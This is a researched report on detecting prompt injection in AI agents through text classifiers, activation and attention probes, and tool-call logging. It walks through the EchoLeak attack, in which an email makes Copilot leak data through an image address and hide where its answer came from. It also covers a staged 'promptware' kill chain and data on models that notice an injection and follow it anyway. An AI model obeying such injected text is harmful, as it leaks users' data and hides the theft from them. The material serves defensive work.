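Training data explains much of the pattern. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 texts from BIPIA, including complete emails and tables. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu added to τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside τ-bench's tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the cases with attacks it had seen in training and 55.8% of those with attacks it hadn't. The small difference is unreliable because only nine attacks were unseen, but having seen an attack in training clearly didn't help much.

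Horizon-Labs had the best results on both collections of agent tasks. Its developers had trained it on structured tool output with instructions planted inside, the same kind of text as in the test. Liu found none of the collections' attacks in the five training sources that contained injections in documents or tool results. A developer choosing a classifier for an email assistant should therefore give more weight to whether it was trained on emails inside tool results than to its overall score on a public test.

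The layout of the text can also affect a detector's error rate. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's results, PIGuard's false positive rate on one set fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in the share of injections caught. The improvement is useful but worrying, because field names have nothing to do with whether a text contains an attack. Even after this change, PIGuard caught only 3% of injections with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless results.

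### Watching what the text does to another model

Known-answer detection uses a model's weakness to injection as the test. The detector chooses a random string, the key, that the attacker doesn't know. It instructs a second language model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, then adds the suspect text. If the model repeats the key, the text evidently didn't distract it. If the key is missing, the detector assumes that the model followed an instruction in the text, and flags it. In symbols, the detector flags text *x* if

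$$k \notin g(s_d \,\|\, x)$$

where *g* is the second model, *s<sub>d</sub>* is the instruction containing the key *k*, and ‖ means that the software joins the two texts together. Security teams do something similar when they open a suspicious file on an isolated computer to see what it does.

A normal model can be too good at this task, because it may repeat the key even when the text contains an injection. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, therefore trained the second model to be easier to hijack. Their training minimises

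$$\beta J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\text{injected}}$$

where each *J* measures how far the model's output is from the key, and *β* sets the relative importance of the two terms. The first term rewards the model for repeating the key after harmless text. The second rewards it for failing to do so after injected text. The researchers alternated this training with a search for attacks that could defeat the current detector.

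The tests of DataSentinel covered seven kinds of language task, including summarising and spam detection, and used 35,700 injected texts. DataSentinel missed at most 7% of injections in any of the main tests and flagged one of 700 harmless texts. Ordinary known-answer detection flagged between 1% and 10% of harmless texts, depending on the task, and missed up to 21% of the injections from one strong attack. DataSentinel was less effective when the injected task was the same as the application's own task.

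DataSentinel's near-perfect results didn't carry over to agents. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran it on AgentDojo, where it flagged only 0.10% of harmless tool results but missed 48.78% of the injected ones. Three of the researchers had also worked on DataSentinel, so they are unlikely to have been biased against it. The most likely explanation is the one Liu found for classifiers, that the texts in the new test were too different from the training texts.

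### Asking another model directly

PromptArmor takes the more obvious approach of asking a general-purpose language model whether the suspect text contains an injection. If the model finds one, it also copies out the injected part. Ordinary software then finds those words in the original, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation, deletes them, and passes the rest to the agent. The email assistant could still summarise the delivery message after PromptArmor removed the sentence about cake.

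Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo's 629 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, using four well-known kinds of attack.

| Model used by PromptArmor | Harmless results flagged | Injected results missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, without a definition of prompt injection | 0.06% | 60.24% |
| GPT-3.5, with a definition | 11.24% | 15.74% |
| GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% |
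| o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% |

The attacks succeeded 54.53% of the time against an undefended agent running on GPT-4.1. The same model caught nearly all of them when its only job was to look for injections, so a model can evidently obey an instruction that it would recognise as suspicious if it were checking for injections.

The model's capability matters a great deal. In DataSentinel's tests, Mistral-7B, a small open model, flagged between 89% and 100% of harmless texts when asked a similar question. In Liu's tests, two other small models received the user's request as well as the tool result. At a 1% false positive rate, they caught 57.4% and 55.3% of the injections in AgentDojo, and 54.3% and 78.3% of those in τ-bench. Today's models are far more capable than any of these and would probably do better.

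PromptArmor may still be less effective against other attacks than its results suggest. AgentDojo's attacks are explicit commands addressed to the model, often with a conspicuous introduction, while the lemon cake sentence is a polite request. Shi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4.1 was unlikely to have memorised AgentDojo's texts during training, so memorisation probably did not inflate the scores, but the attacks' explicit wording still could have.

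### Independent tests of commercial filters

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters and general-purpose models. None of the three researchers works for a company that sells filters. Their prompt-injection test used two public datasets. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, caught 95.6% of injections and flagged 14.4% of harmless prompts. PIGuard, which anyone can download, caught 92.1% and flagged 0.3%.

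No general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%, but Waibl and colleagues asked them to look for harmful content rather than for injections. A model that did this correctly would let the lemon cake email through, because a recipe isn't harmful. The low figure therefore doesn't contradict PromptArmor's results.

PIGuard's false-positive rate was 0.3% on prompts, but at its standard threshold it flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, almost a hundred times the rate. The figures can both be correct because they are for different kinds of text, but a buyer who saw only the first would expect far fewer false alarms on tool output than PIGuard produced in AgentDojo.

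*LogJack* (Shah, April 2026) tested filters on injected text in cloud logs and similar records, using 32 attacks and 10 harmless controls.

| Filter | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield | 1 of 32 |
| Google's Model Armor | 0 of 32 |
| ProtectAI's open classifier | 1 of 32, and it flagged one harmless control |

Shah gives no detection rate for Amazon's filter because it doesn't inspect tool results. Shah works for Amazon, which competes with Microsoft and Google, but did the study independently. The test is small and one person wrote all the attacks, so the exact rates aren't very reliable. Still, a filter that catches 95% of such attacks could not plausibly catch none of 32 by chance. The companies may have improved their filters since April.

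### Ten injections in a million documents

Suppose a company's assistant reads 1,000,000 documents in a year, and 10 contain an injection. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true rate. The company's detector catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, which is better than the results for most of the classifiers above on tool results.

The detector catches an average of 9.9 injections. It also flags 1% of the 999,990 harmless documents, or about 10,000, so only about one alarm in a thousand is correct. If an analyst needs two minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes more than 330 hours.

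The general formula, as Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give it, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where *π* is the share of documents that contain an attack, TPR is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and FPR is its false positive rate. When *π* is tiny, the harmless documents dominate the bottom of the fraction.

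This is hard to see in published tests because they contain so many attacks. Abbasi and colleagues examined 11 evaluations of detectors that use records of agents' behaviour to identify hijacked agents, and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. None of the evaluations varied that share. Shire and Kim did the calculation for their two neural classifiers, using a threshold tuned separately for each.

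| Share of prompts that are injections | True alarms, better classifier | True alarms, other classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 89.3% | 81.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 43.1% | 28.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.0% | 3.8% |

Injections are a hundred times rarer in the company's million documents than in the last row of the table. To have only one false alarm for each true one, the company would need a false positive rate of about 0.001%, or one harmless document in 100,000. PromptArmor's lowest rate with a capable model, 0.07% with GPT-4o, would still produce about 700 false alarms for 10 true ones.

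A developer would also have trouble proving that a detector was good enough. To be 95% confident that its false alarm rate was below one in 100,000, they would have to test it on roughly 300,000 harmless documents without a single false alarm. At its standard threshold, the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of Liu's 1,872 harmless tool results from the two collections of agent tasks. That is an excellent result, but at the same confidence level the true rate could still be as high as 0.16%, which would give the company 1,600 false alarms a year.

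The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how common attacks are. An assistant that reads messages from the public may receive many more injections than one that reads only internal documents. If one document in 100 were an injection, half of the illustrative detector's alarms would be true, and a security team could reasonably check them.

### What a partial filter can still do

Attackers who adapt to a detector lower its measured performance. Liu's attacks all came from existing collections, so Liu describes the detection rates as upper bounds. Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor against an automated attacker that adapted to it. PromptArmor missed 2.26% of the injected results, compared with 4.86% of those from a version of the same attacker that developed its attacks against undefended agents. This suggests that the adaptive version wasn't very good at adapting, and a determined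 person could well do better.

Defenders can reply that an imperfect filter can still be useful, because it stops careless attackers and forces others to spend more time on each attempt. OWASP's *Input threats* makes the same argument for limiting how often someone may use a model. These limits slow attackers down, which makes attacks take more effort and gives defenders time to notice them.

A filter's alarm can also help the security team find other injections. If the filter catches one email from a stranger, the team can search the mail log for everyone else that person wrote to. Suppose the stranger sends ten differently worded emails and the filter catches half of all injections. If its verdicts are independent, the chance that it misses all ten is about one in a thousand. In practice the emails would probably resemble one another, so the chance would be higher. Ten identical emails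 would all get the same verdict.

A false alarm also does less harm if the response is mild. OWASP warns that aggressive responses disrupt legitimate use, and says logging alone may be enough when the detector's confidence is low. The company with 10,000 false alarms could store the scores without showing them to anyone, and use them only when something else looked wrong. A detector with a likelihood ratio of 99 raises odds from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. That is too weak for an alert on its own, but it would be valuable if an analyst already had an independent reason to suspect the email.

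This reply is convincing for investigation and for nuisance attacks. It is much less convincing for an agent that can move money or delete files, because a single missed injection may do all the damage.

### How the text does on the three tests

The record exists if the developer keeps a complete log of the model's input. Previews like those in the MCP logs could leave out the injected instruction.

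How well injections can be distinguished from harmless text depends on the detector and the material. In BELLS-O, PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections and flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts, a likelihood ratio of about 300. On AgentDojo, with its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless results, its ratio was about 2. Horizon-Labs had a ratio of about 82 in the same AgentDojo test, which is very good evidence by the standards of ordinary log analysis but not enough for attacks as rare as one in 100,000. None of these ratios can be treated as a fixed property of the text, the way a Windows event number has a fixed meaning.

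The last test is whether the attacker can avoid leaving the evidence. A complete log will contain the injected text, but the attacker chooses the wording, so a known phrase, like a malicious file's hash, is easy to change. The attacker can't leave out the request itself, because the model has to understand what to do. The registry key behind every scheduled task is similarly unavoidable, but harmless tasks create it too, just as harmless emails are full of requests.

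Current detectors still struggle with injections like the lemon cake email, which ask a model to do something harmless but unrelated to the user's task. BIPIA has a category for these injections. In Liu's study, PIGuard caught 93% of them, but it had been trained on BIPIA's own material. The next best detector caught 39%, and none of the others caught more than 20%.

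## Can prompt injection be detected in the model's internal activity?

A model's internal activity often shows that a document contains an instruction, and sometimes that the model is about to follow it. But common tests make these signals look better than they are, and normally only those running the model can record them.

A model's internal activity consists mainly of activations, which are the numbers it computes for each token at each layer, and attention weights, which determine how much one token affects another. If the user asked only for a summary of the lemon cake email, the activations might change when the model takes on a second task, adding a recipe. A detector that reads the activations would only have to determine whether the model is treating the recipe request as a task, not whether the request looks malicious.

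### Comparing activations before and after an email

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, call this change "task drift". In the email assistant, their method would work like this:

1. The software gives the model the user's request for a summary, without the email, and asks it to list every request it is about to carry out. It records the activations at the last token, before the model answers.
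2. The software does the same again with the email included.
3. It subtracts the first set of activations from the second.
4. A probe, which is a small classifier, turns the difference into a score.

In symbols, the probe receives

$$\Delta = a(\text{request} + \text{email}) - a(\text{request})$$

where *a* stands for the activations at the last token. The user's request is in both terms, so the difference mostly reflects what the email added.

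The researchers built more than 500,000 examples, mostly from questions about Wikipedia passages. They poisoned some by inserting a second task into the passage. The training tasks were ordinary, such as trivia questions, while the test tasks included jailbreaks, harmful requests and programming exercises. The best probe for each of the six models scored at least 0.99 on AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input.

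The probe for one model scored 0.934 on a harder collection of about 13,000 examples, which included longer documents, other languages and synthetic emails. Retraining on similar material raised the score to 0.989.

The most interesting test used the same questions in both groups. In one group, the passage included an instruction to answer the question, and in the other, the question was a natural part of the prose. Probes on early layers did little better than guessing, but those on later layers scored about 0.99. The later layers evidently contain information about both a sentence's topic and whether it works as an instruction.

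The method can't show whether the model carried out the inserted task. In a related version, the signal was about equally strong whether or not the model did so.

### Measuring attention to the original instruction

Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel, each with its own weights. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) found that during an injection some heads shift weight from the original instruction to the injected one, which the paper calls the "distraction effect".

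To find those heads, they had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences, then made a second set by adding a simple injection to each. They measured how much attention every head gave the original instruction in both sets. A head counted as important only if its average attention for the normal sentences, minus four standard deviations, was above its average for the attacks plus four standard deviations. They made this selection once, without using an existing collection of attacks.

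To check a new input, the software calculates a focus score:

$$FS = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{(l,h)\in H}\;\sum_{i\in I}\alpha_i^{l,h}$$

Here *H* is the set of important heads and *I* is the set of token positions in the original instruction. The term *α* is the weight that head *h* in layer *l* gives to position *i* just before the model writes its first token. The software flags the input if the score falls below a threshold. In the email assistant, a low score would mean these heads gave little weight to the request for a summary.

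Hung and colleagues tested five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets and improved on earlier detectors by up to 10 AUROC points. Attacks that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the instruction.

### Later tests on agents

*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) repeated the attention test with the same five models. The average AUROC was 0.97 on one of the original datasets, which confirms the earlier result, but 0.57 on AgentDojo's simulated agent tasks.

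The original detector struggles on AgentDojo partly because the tool results are long and structured, and the focus scores of harmless and attacked inputs largely overlap. In one model, attention to the user's instruction rose during an attack in about 42% of the heads. The original method discards such heads. Kawasaki and Lee kept all the heads and learned a weight for each, which raised the average to 0.94 after training on AgentDojo. Training on other collections gave only 0.62 to 0.65. The exact figures are uncertain because they had just 51 AgentDojo samples, but the original detector clearly shouldn't be used in an agent without new tests.

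Probes on activations seemed to do much better. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained them on eight open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters. The probes read the activations just before the agent responds to a tool result. The probe at each model's best layer scored between 0.934 and 0.979 on attacks, applications and system prompts that were all absent from training.

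In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) show why such scores are hard to interpret. They built a detector that used only seven numbers, such as how many messages the conversation contained and how long the latest tool result was, and neither the model's activations nor the words themselves. It scored 0.91 to 0.96 on the same kind of test in applications it hadn't been trained on. AgentDojo's injections tend to arrive at predictable moments and make the text longer, so a probe can score well by learning those patterns. Testing on new attacks and applications doesn't reveal the problem if they share the same patterns.

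Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with harmless versions of the same moment. They also trained new probes on data that included some of these harmless versions. The table gives the share of cases flagged at the default threshold, as a median across six open models.

| What the agent has just read | Standard probe | New probe | New probe, unfamiliar applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 58% |
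| The same material without an injection | 80% | 17% | 6% |
| A harmless notice laid out like an attack | 98% | 11% | 10% |
| A harmless request to a human reader | 90% | 33% | 15% |

The standard probe detected some signal of the injection, since it usually scored an attack higher than the matching clean conversation. However, its default threshold was almost useless for the email assistant because it flagged 90% of harmless requests. The new probe was much better but missed many plain-text attacks in unfamiliar applications.

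*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports similar losses when activation probes are tested on unfamiliar datasets. In tests on 18 datasets, the probes scored 8.0 to 16.5 points lower when a whole dataset was new to them than when they had trained on other examples from the same datasets.

### Noticing an injection and following it

The email assistant's operator would most like to know whether the model is about to follow the stranger's instructions. But developers trained many of these probes to detect whether an injection is present, which is a different question.

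In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) gave two open models 2,000 attacks each and used another model to judge which ones had worked. They then measured how well five internal signals distinguished attacks from 1,000 harmless inputs, testing successful and failed attacks separately. The figures are AUROC scores.

| Signal | Qwen3.6, successful | Qwen3.6, failed | Gemma 4, successful | Gemma 4, failed |
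|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Probe of Dong and colleagues | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

PIShield is a probe trained to tell clean prompts from injected ones. J-Lens translates activations into words the model might be about to use, and the researchers looked for words related to attacks. Both methods detected failed attacks better than successful ones, probably because blatant injections are easy for the detector to recognise and for the model to reject. If so, a security team relying on PIShield would get its clearest alarms about failed attacks, which matter least.

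Attention Tracker did best on successful attacks, which makes sense because the model has to draw on the injected text to follow it. This result is compatible with its poor results on AgentDojo. Gupta and Tembey put every attack into one simple layout, with the user's task and the outside content clearly labelled, while Kawasaki and Lee used long tool results. The successful and failed attacks may have differed in wording or length, so attention to the injected text may not explain the whole gap between them.

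The role probe comes from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), which tests whether a model internally represents outside text as if it came from someone with more authority. Gupta and Tembey report that attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the injected text looked least like a user's message inside the model, and 70% of the time when it looked most like one. The probe comes close to directly measuring what goes wrong in the lemon cake example. But the original paper leaves open whether it can be used for detection, and Gupta and Tembey had to adapt it for their test.

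A model can also recognise an attack and go along with it. Dong and colleagues examined 634 moments in one model when their probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of these, according to Gupta and Tembey, the model wrote in its reasoning that there was a risk, then took no defensive action. Dong and colleagues also inserted a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning when the probe's score was high. This cut the success rate of difficult attacks on one model from 34.6% to zero.

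### Does the signal mean malice?

None of these signals measures the sender's intentions. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge this, and consider a model to have malfunctioned if it follows any instruction in outside material, even a harmless one. That rule is reasonable for an assistant that only summarises, but not for an agent whose user has told it to follow the steps in a manual.

*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes instructions that conflict with the user's task from those that help with it. For example, if a user wants an essay improved and a grammar tool advises shortening the sentences, the model should follow that advice. The detector records the attention between every token of a tool result and every token of the user's request, across all heads and layers. A classifier then uses this record to label the tool result as containing a conflicting instruction,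 a helpful instruction or no instruction.

The researchers tested AlignSentinel on examples that GPT-4o had written for eight kinds of application, including helpful instructions. The older methods did badly on indirect injections. The activation method of Abdelnabi and colleagues wrongly flagged between 1% and 37% of harmless tool results, depending on the application, and missed between 10% and 39% of injections. Attention Tracker flagged up to 15% and missed up to 49%. On average across the applications, AlignSentinel flagged at most 3% and missed at most 5% with each of three models.

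This is a better question than whether an instruction is present, because the answer for the same lemon cake sentence would depend on whether the user had asked for a summary or for help with a recipe. But the question still doesn't cover a common kind of email. A colleague's request to confirm attendance at an event doesn't help with the summary, but it isn't an attempt to redirect the model either. Kale and Vishwanath's harmless requests were of this kind, and their improved probe flagged a third of them in familiar applications.

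The standard probe raises an alarm about 1.1 times as often for a plain-text attack as for a harmless request addressed to a person. This likelihood ratio is about 3 for the improved probe, or 4 in unfamiliar applications. These rough figures, calculated from medians, are well below the best text detector's ratio of 82 on AgentDojo, but the harmless text in that test was ordinary tool results, which are easier to distinguish from attacks.

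With a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of ordinary tool results in the training applications, the improved probe caught a median 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. Emails contain many more requests than AgentDojo's tool results, so in the email assistant the probe would probably flag more than 1% of ordinary emails.

To test whether the activations improved detection, Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple text classifier, based on word frequencies, with the same harmless examples. It separated AgentDojo's attacks from the matching clean conversations at least as well as the probe did. The probe was better at catching plain-text attacks, and its threshold transferred better to unfamiliar applications, where the probe caught 82% of successful attacks and the text classifier caught 38%. The activations therefore help, but much of the improvement comes from better training examples.

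### Who can record the signal?

A company that runs an open model on its own servers can record activations and attention. A probe on activations adds little computation because the model already produces them. Recording attention can take more memory. In Kawasaki and Lee's setup, saving all the attention weights raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for an input of 2,048 tokens.

A customer who uses a closed model over the internet normally receives its text but not its activations or attention weights, so the customer depends on the supplier to run the detector and report the result. Kale and Vishwanath say that Anthropic already runs prompt-injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe on the company's servers that scans files, web pages and other tool results before the coding agent reads them. If something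 looks like an attack, the probe adds a warning to the agent's context. A customer's security team could log the same warning if the supplier delivered it in a searchable form.

Customers might also run a small open model alongside the closed one. Dong and colleagues fed text from other models' agent runs to an 8-billion-parameter model. A probe on that model's activations detected injections about as well as the probes built for the models that had produced the runs. This is a practical way to detect an injection, but it can't directly show whether the closed model is about to follow it, because the small model may react differently.

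A model's activations can be recreated later, whereas a Windows event is lost if auditing was off. Kale and Vishwanath obtained activations by rerunning the model on saved conversations. An investigator with the full context window and the same version of the model could do this weeks after an incident. For a closed model, only the supplier could do so.

ATT&CK would have more trouble with the format, because a probe's score, unlike event 4698, has no fixed meaning. It depends on the model, the layer and the training examples. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the most informative layer was the second of 32 in one model and the 38th of 78 in another. A score of 0.8 at one company may not mean the same as 0.8 at another, or even at the same company after it changes models. MITRE could place the scores under Application Log Content, but each entry would be of little use unless it identified the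 model and the probe.

An attacker can't hijack a model without changing what it computes, so a successful injection must leave some internal trace, but a particular probe may not measure that trace. Kale and Vishwanath warn that attackers who know about a probe can design inputs whose activations look harmless. Dong and colleagues' probes still scored at least 0.956 against two kinds of adapted attack, but neither attack was refined using the probe's scores.

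## Can prompt injection be detected in what the agent does?

An agent's actions are some of the best evidence of a harmful injection, but they usually show its consequences rather than the injection itself. A security team can often find out that an agent ran a program or sent a file, but it is much harder to tell whether the user wanted that. An injection that only changes the wording of an answer may involve no unusual action.

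### Records from the systems an agent uses

The software that carries out an agent's tool calls often keeps records. If a coding agent runs a command on a laptop, the operating system can record the new process as it would if a person had run the command. Storage services can log the documents an agent opens, firewalls can log its network connections, and identity systems can log its use of passwords and access tokens. ATT&CK already has data components for all of these activities, so a company may be collecting most of the records before it installs its first agent.

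These records often don't show that an agent was responsible. If the email assistant uses an employee's account, the mail server records the employee's name whichever of them sent the message. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five other agencies co-wrote, recommends giving each agent its own identity, with its own keys or certificates. An analyst could then at least separate the assistant's emails from the employee's.

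The record closest to the model's decision is a log of its tool calls. The operating system can't produce that log, so it has to come from the agent software.

### What agent software can log

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry. It describes each operation as a span, which is a record with a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for carrying out a tool call, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define one for running an agent. The table shows what some of the fields in these spans would contain if a stranger's email got the email assistant to forward a confidential document.

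| Field | Recorded by default? | Content in this case |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | Yes | The "send mail" tool |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Yes, if available | A code for this call |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Yes, if available | A code for the session in which the user asked for a summary |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | No | The stranger's address and the document |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | No | Confirmation that the email went out |
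| `gen_ai.input.messages` | No | The user's request and the stranger's email |

With the default settings, the log records that the assistant sent an email, which it may do hundreds of times a day. The last three rows contain most of what would distinguish the theft from ordinary work.

OpenTelemetry leaves this content out because it is large, often sensitive, and sometimes subject to privacy rules. For live systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, the project recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the span. An investigator could then follow the reference from a suspicious tool call to the stored text.

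If the log records message content, an analyst could establish that the stranger's email came from a "read mail" call and that the "send mail" call followed it. This is possible because OpenTelemetry requires input messages to be in the order the model received them, and its example gives a tool call and its result the same ID. This order wouldn't prove that the email caused the second call, but it would narrow the search considerably.

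The format isn't final. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry still listed both sets of conventions as "Development", and it has since moved them to a separate repository. An undated article by TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, describes them as an emerging vocabulary rather than a finished schema. Developers may also have to add logging by hand for tools that automatic logging doesn't cover. MITRE could name these fields in an ATT&CK analytic today but might have to revise the analytic if the names changed.

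### What governments and Microsoft advise

The Australian guidance is a joint publication by six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Of the two American agencies, the NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May.

The agencies want much more logging than OpenTelemetry's defaults provide. They recommend recording an agent's tool use and the results, the information it retrieved, and any changes to its identity or privileges. They also recommend monitoring its prompts, memory use and internal reasoning.

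The guidance acknowledges that agents are difficult to monitor. Long reasoning chains and large contexts produce huge logs, much of which is repetitive or loosely structured. Tools may run outside the system that monitors the agent, and an agent may act faster than people can follow. The guidance says what kinds of information to keep but doesn't specify events or fields, so it is closer to ATLAS's logging advice than to an ATT&CK analytic.

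Microsoft's playbook of March 2026 is more concrete, at least for customers who use Microsoft's security products. It has five steps.

| Step | Main products and records |
|---|---|
| Gain visibility | Defender for Cloud Apps finds AI tools that staff use without approval, and Purview finds sensitive files |
| Monitor prompt activity | Purview logs AI interactions with sensitive data, and a log called CloudAppEvents captures unusual AI behaviour |
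| Secure access | Entra ID limits which tools and devices can reach company data |
| Investigate and respond | Sentinel connects AI activity with web addresses and file use, and Purview's audit logs supply further detail |
| Continuous oversight | The company keeps a list of approved AI tools and trains its staff |

The second and fourth steps depend most on detection, while the third is mainly about prevention. Connecting AI activity with web addresses and files is a sound idea, and resembles how ATT&CK's analytics combine several events. But the playbook gives no search query, threshold or detection rate, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

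### EchoLeak, stage by stage

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can answer questions using an employee's emails and files. One email from outside the company could make Copilot leak confidential information without the employee clicking anything. Researchers at Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June.

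Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack as the first real-world exploit of its kind. It was real in that it worked on a product many companies used, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. There are no logs from a known victim to examine, so the only option is to work out what traces each stage could have left.

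The attack began with an email that read like an ordinary business request to its recipient, and Microsoft's injection classifier missed it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. It followed the email's instructions and put confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software then automatically tried to load the image, which sent the address and the confidential information in it to the attacker's server through a trusted Microsoft service.

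| Stage | Possible record | Who could check it | What might stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | The mail log and the email itself | The customer | Very little |
| Copilot retrieves the email | Copilot's audit record | The customer, if auditing is on | An outside email used alongside internal files |
| Copilot writes its answer | The stored text of the answer | The customer, with a separate search tool | Company data inside an image address |
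| The software loads the image | A browser or network log | The customer | Very little, unless the log includes the full address |
| The data reaches the attacker | A log of the Microsoft service's outgoing requests | Microsoft | A request to an unfamiliar server |

The second row looks the most promising. According to Microsoft, Copilot's audit records refer to every file, document and email that Copilot used to answer a request. A later version of the format has a field, `XPIADetected`, that marks any resource in which Microsoft detected an injection. This comes close to what an ATT&CK analytic needs, because it is a named field that links a suspected injection to a particular email.

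However, the field only stores the result of Microsoft's detection. EchoLeak's email got past the classifier, so the field would probably have been false. A defender who relied on it would still have had the weaknesses of a text detector.

The evidence in the third row is stronger but harder to search. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft's audit log deliberately leaves out the text of prompts and answers. Customers can get the text through Purview eDiscovery, a tool for legal and compliance investigations. A rule that searched only the audit log could not have found the image address.

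Reddy and Gujral also point out that the email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee had no visible clue to where the answer came from. They link this step to US government security controls on the content of audit records. Audit records are the right remedy because the attacker's instruction can change the answer but can't directly change a log that other software writes.

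But that log has to be complete. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that in July 2025, Copilot sometimes returned information from a file without a matching entry in the audit log. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), which draws on an article by the researcher who found the gap, adds that the gap affected files in SharePoint Online. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* reports that Microsoft fixed it on 17 August without notifying customers.

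Datadog Security Labs found a different gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. Some changes to an agent's settings produced no log entries, although Microsoft's documentation said they would. A defender should test an agent's logging before relying on it, though none of this shows that EchoLeak's records would have been missing.

The last row of the table reflects a more general problem, which is that the clearest sign of the theft, a connection to the attacker's server, could occur on a system the customer doesn't control. In a related demonstration called ShadowLeak, an email got ChatGPT's research agent to find sensitive information in a Gmail inbox and send it out through a web request. Because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, the request might not appear in the user's browser or in records from the user's company's machines, according to *Compositional Threat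 Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by early August 2025. Here too, the evidence was a researcher's demonstration rather than a known theft.

### Injection as the first stage of a longer attack

Defenders often detect conventional intrusions by what the attacker does after breaking in. They may miss the theft of a password but notice the malware, unusual logins or large data transfers that follow. If prompt injections also lead to longer attacks, missing the injection itself matters less.

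*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) argues that prompt injection attacks increasingly happen in a sequence of stages, known as a kill chain. The paper calls prompts that work like malware "promptware". The first two columns below follow the paper, and the third is a rough guide to where a defender might look.

| Stage | What happens | Possible record |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The injected text enters the context window | The model's input |
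| Privilege escalation | The model disregards its restrictions | Usually none outside the model |
| Reconnaissance | The injected prompt gets the model to find out which files and tools are available | Tool calls, if the model makes any |
| Persistence | The text stays in a mailbox, a document or the agent's memory | The stored text or a change to the memory |
| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | Repeated network connections |
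| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or applications | Outgoing messages and calls to other applications |
| Actions on objective | The agent steals data, transfers money or runs harmful code | The records that each action normally leaves |

Brodt and colleagues counted the stages in 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026.

| Period | Total | Two or three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
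|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| All | 36 | 14 | 13 | 9 |

They report that at least 21 attacks had four or more stages, although their breakdown adds up to 22. None had more than five stages, and only two used prompts alone to keep receiving new instructions from the attacker.

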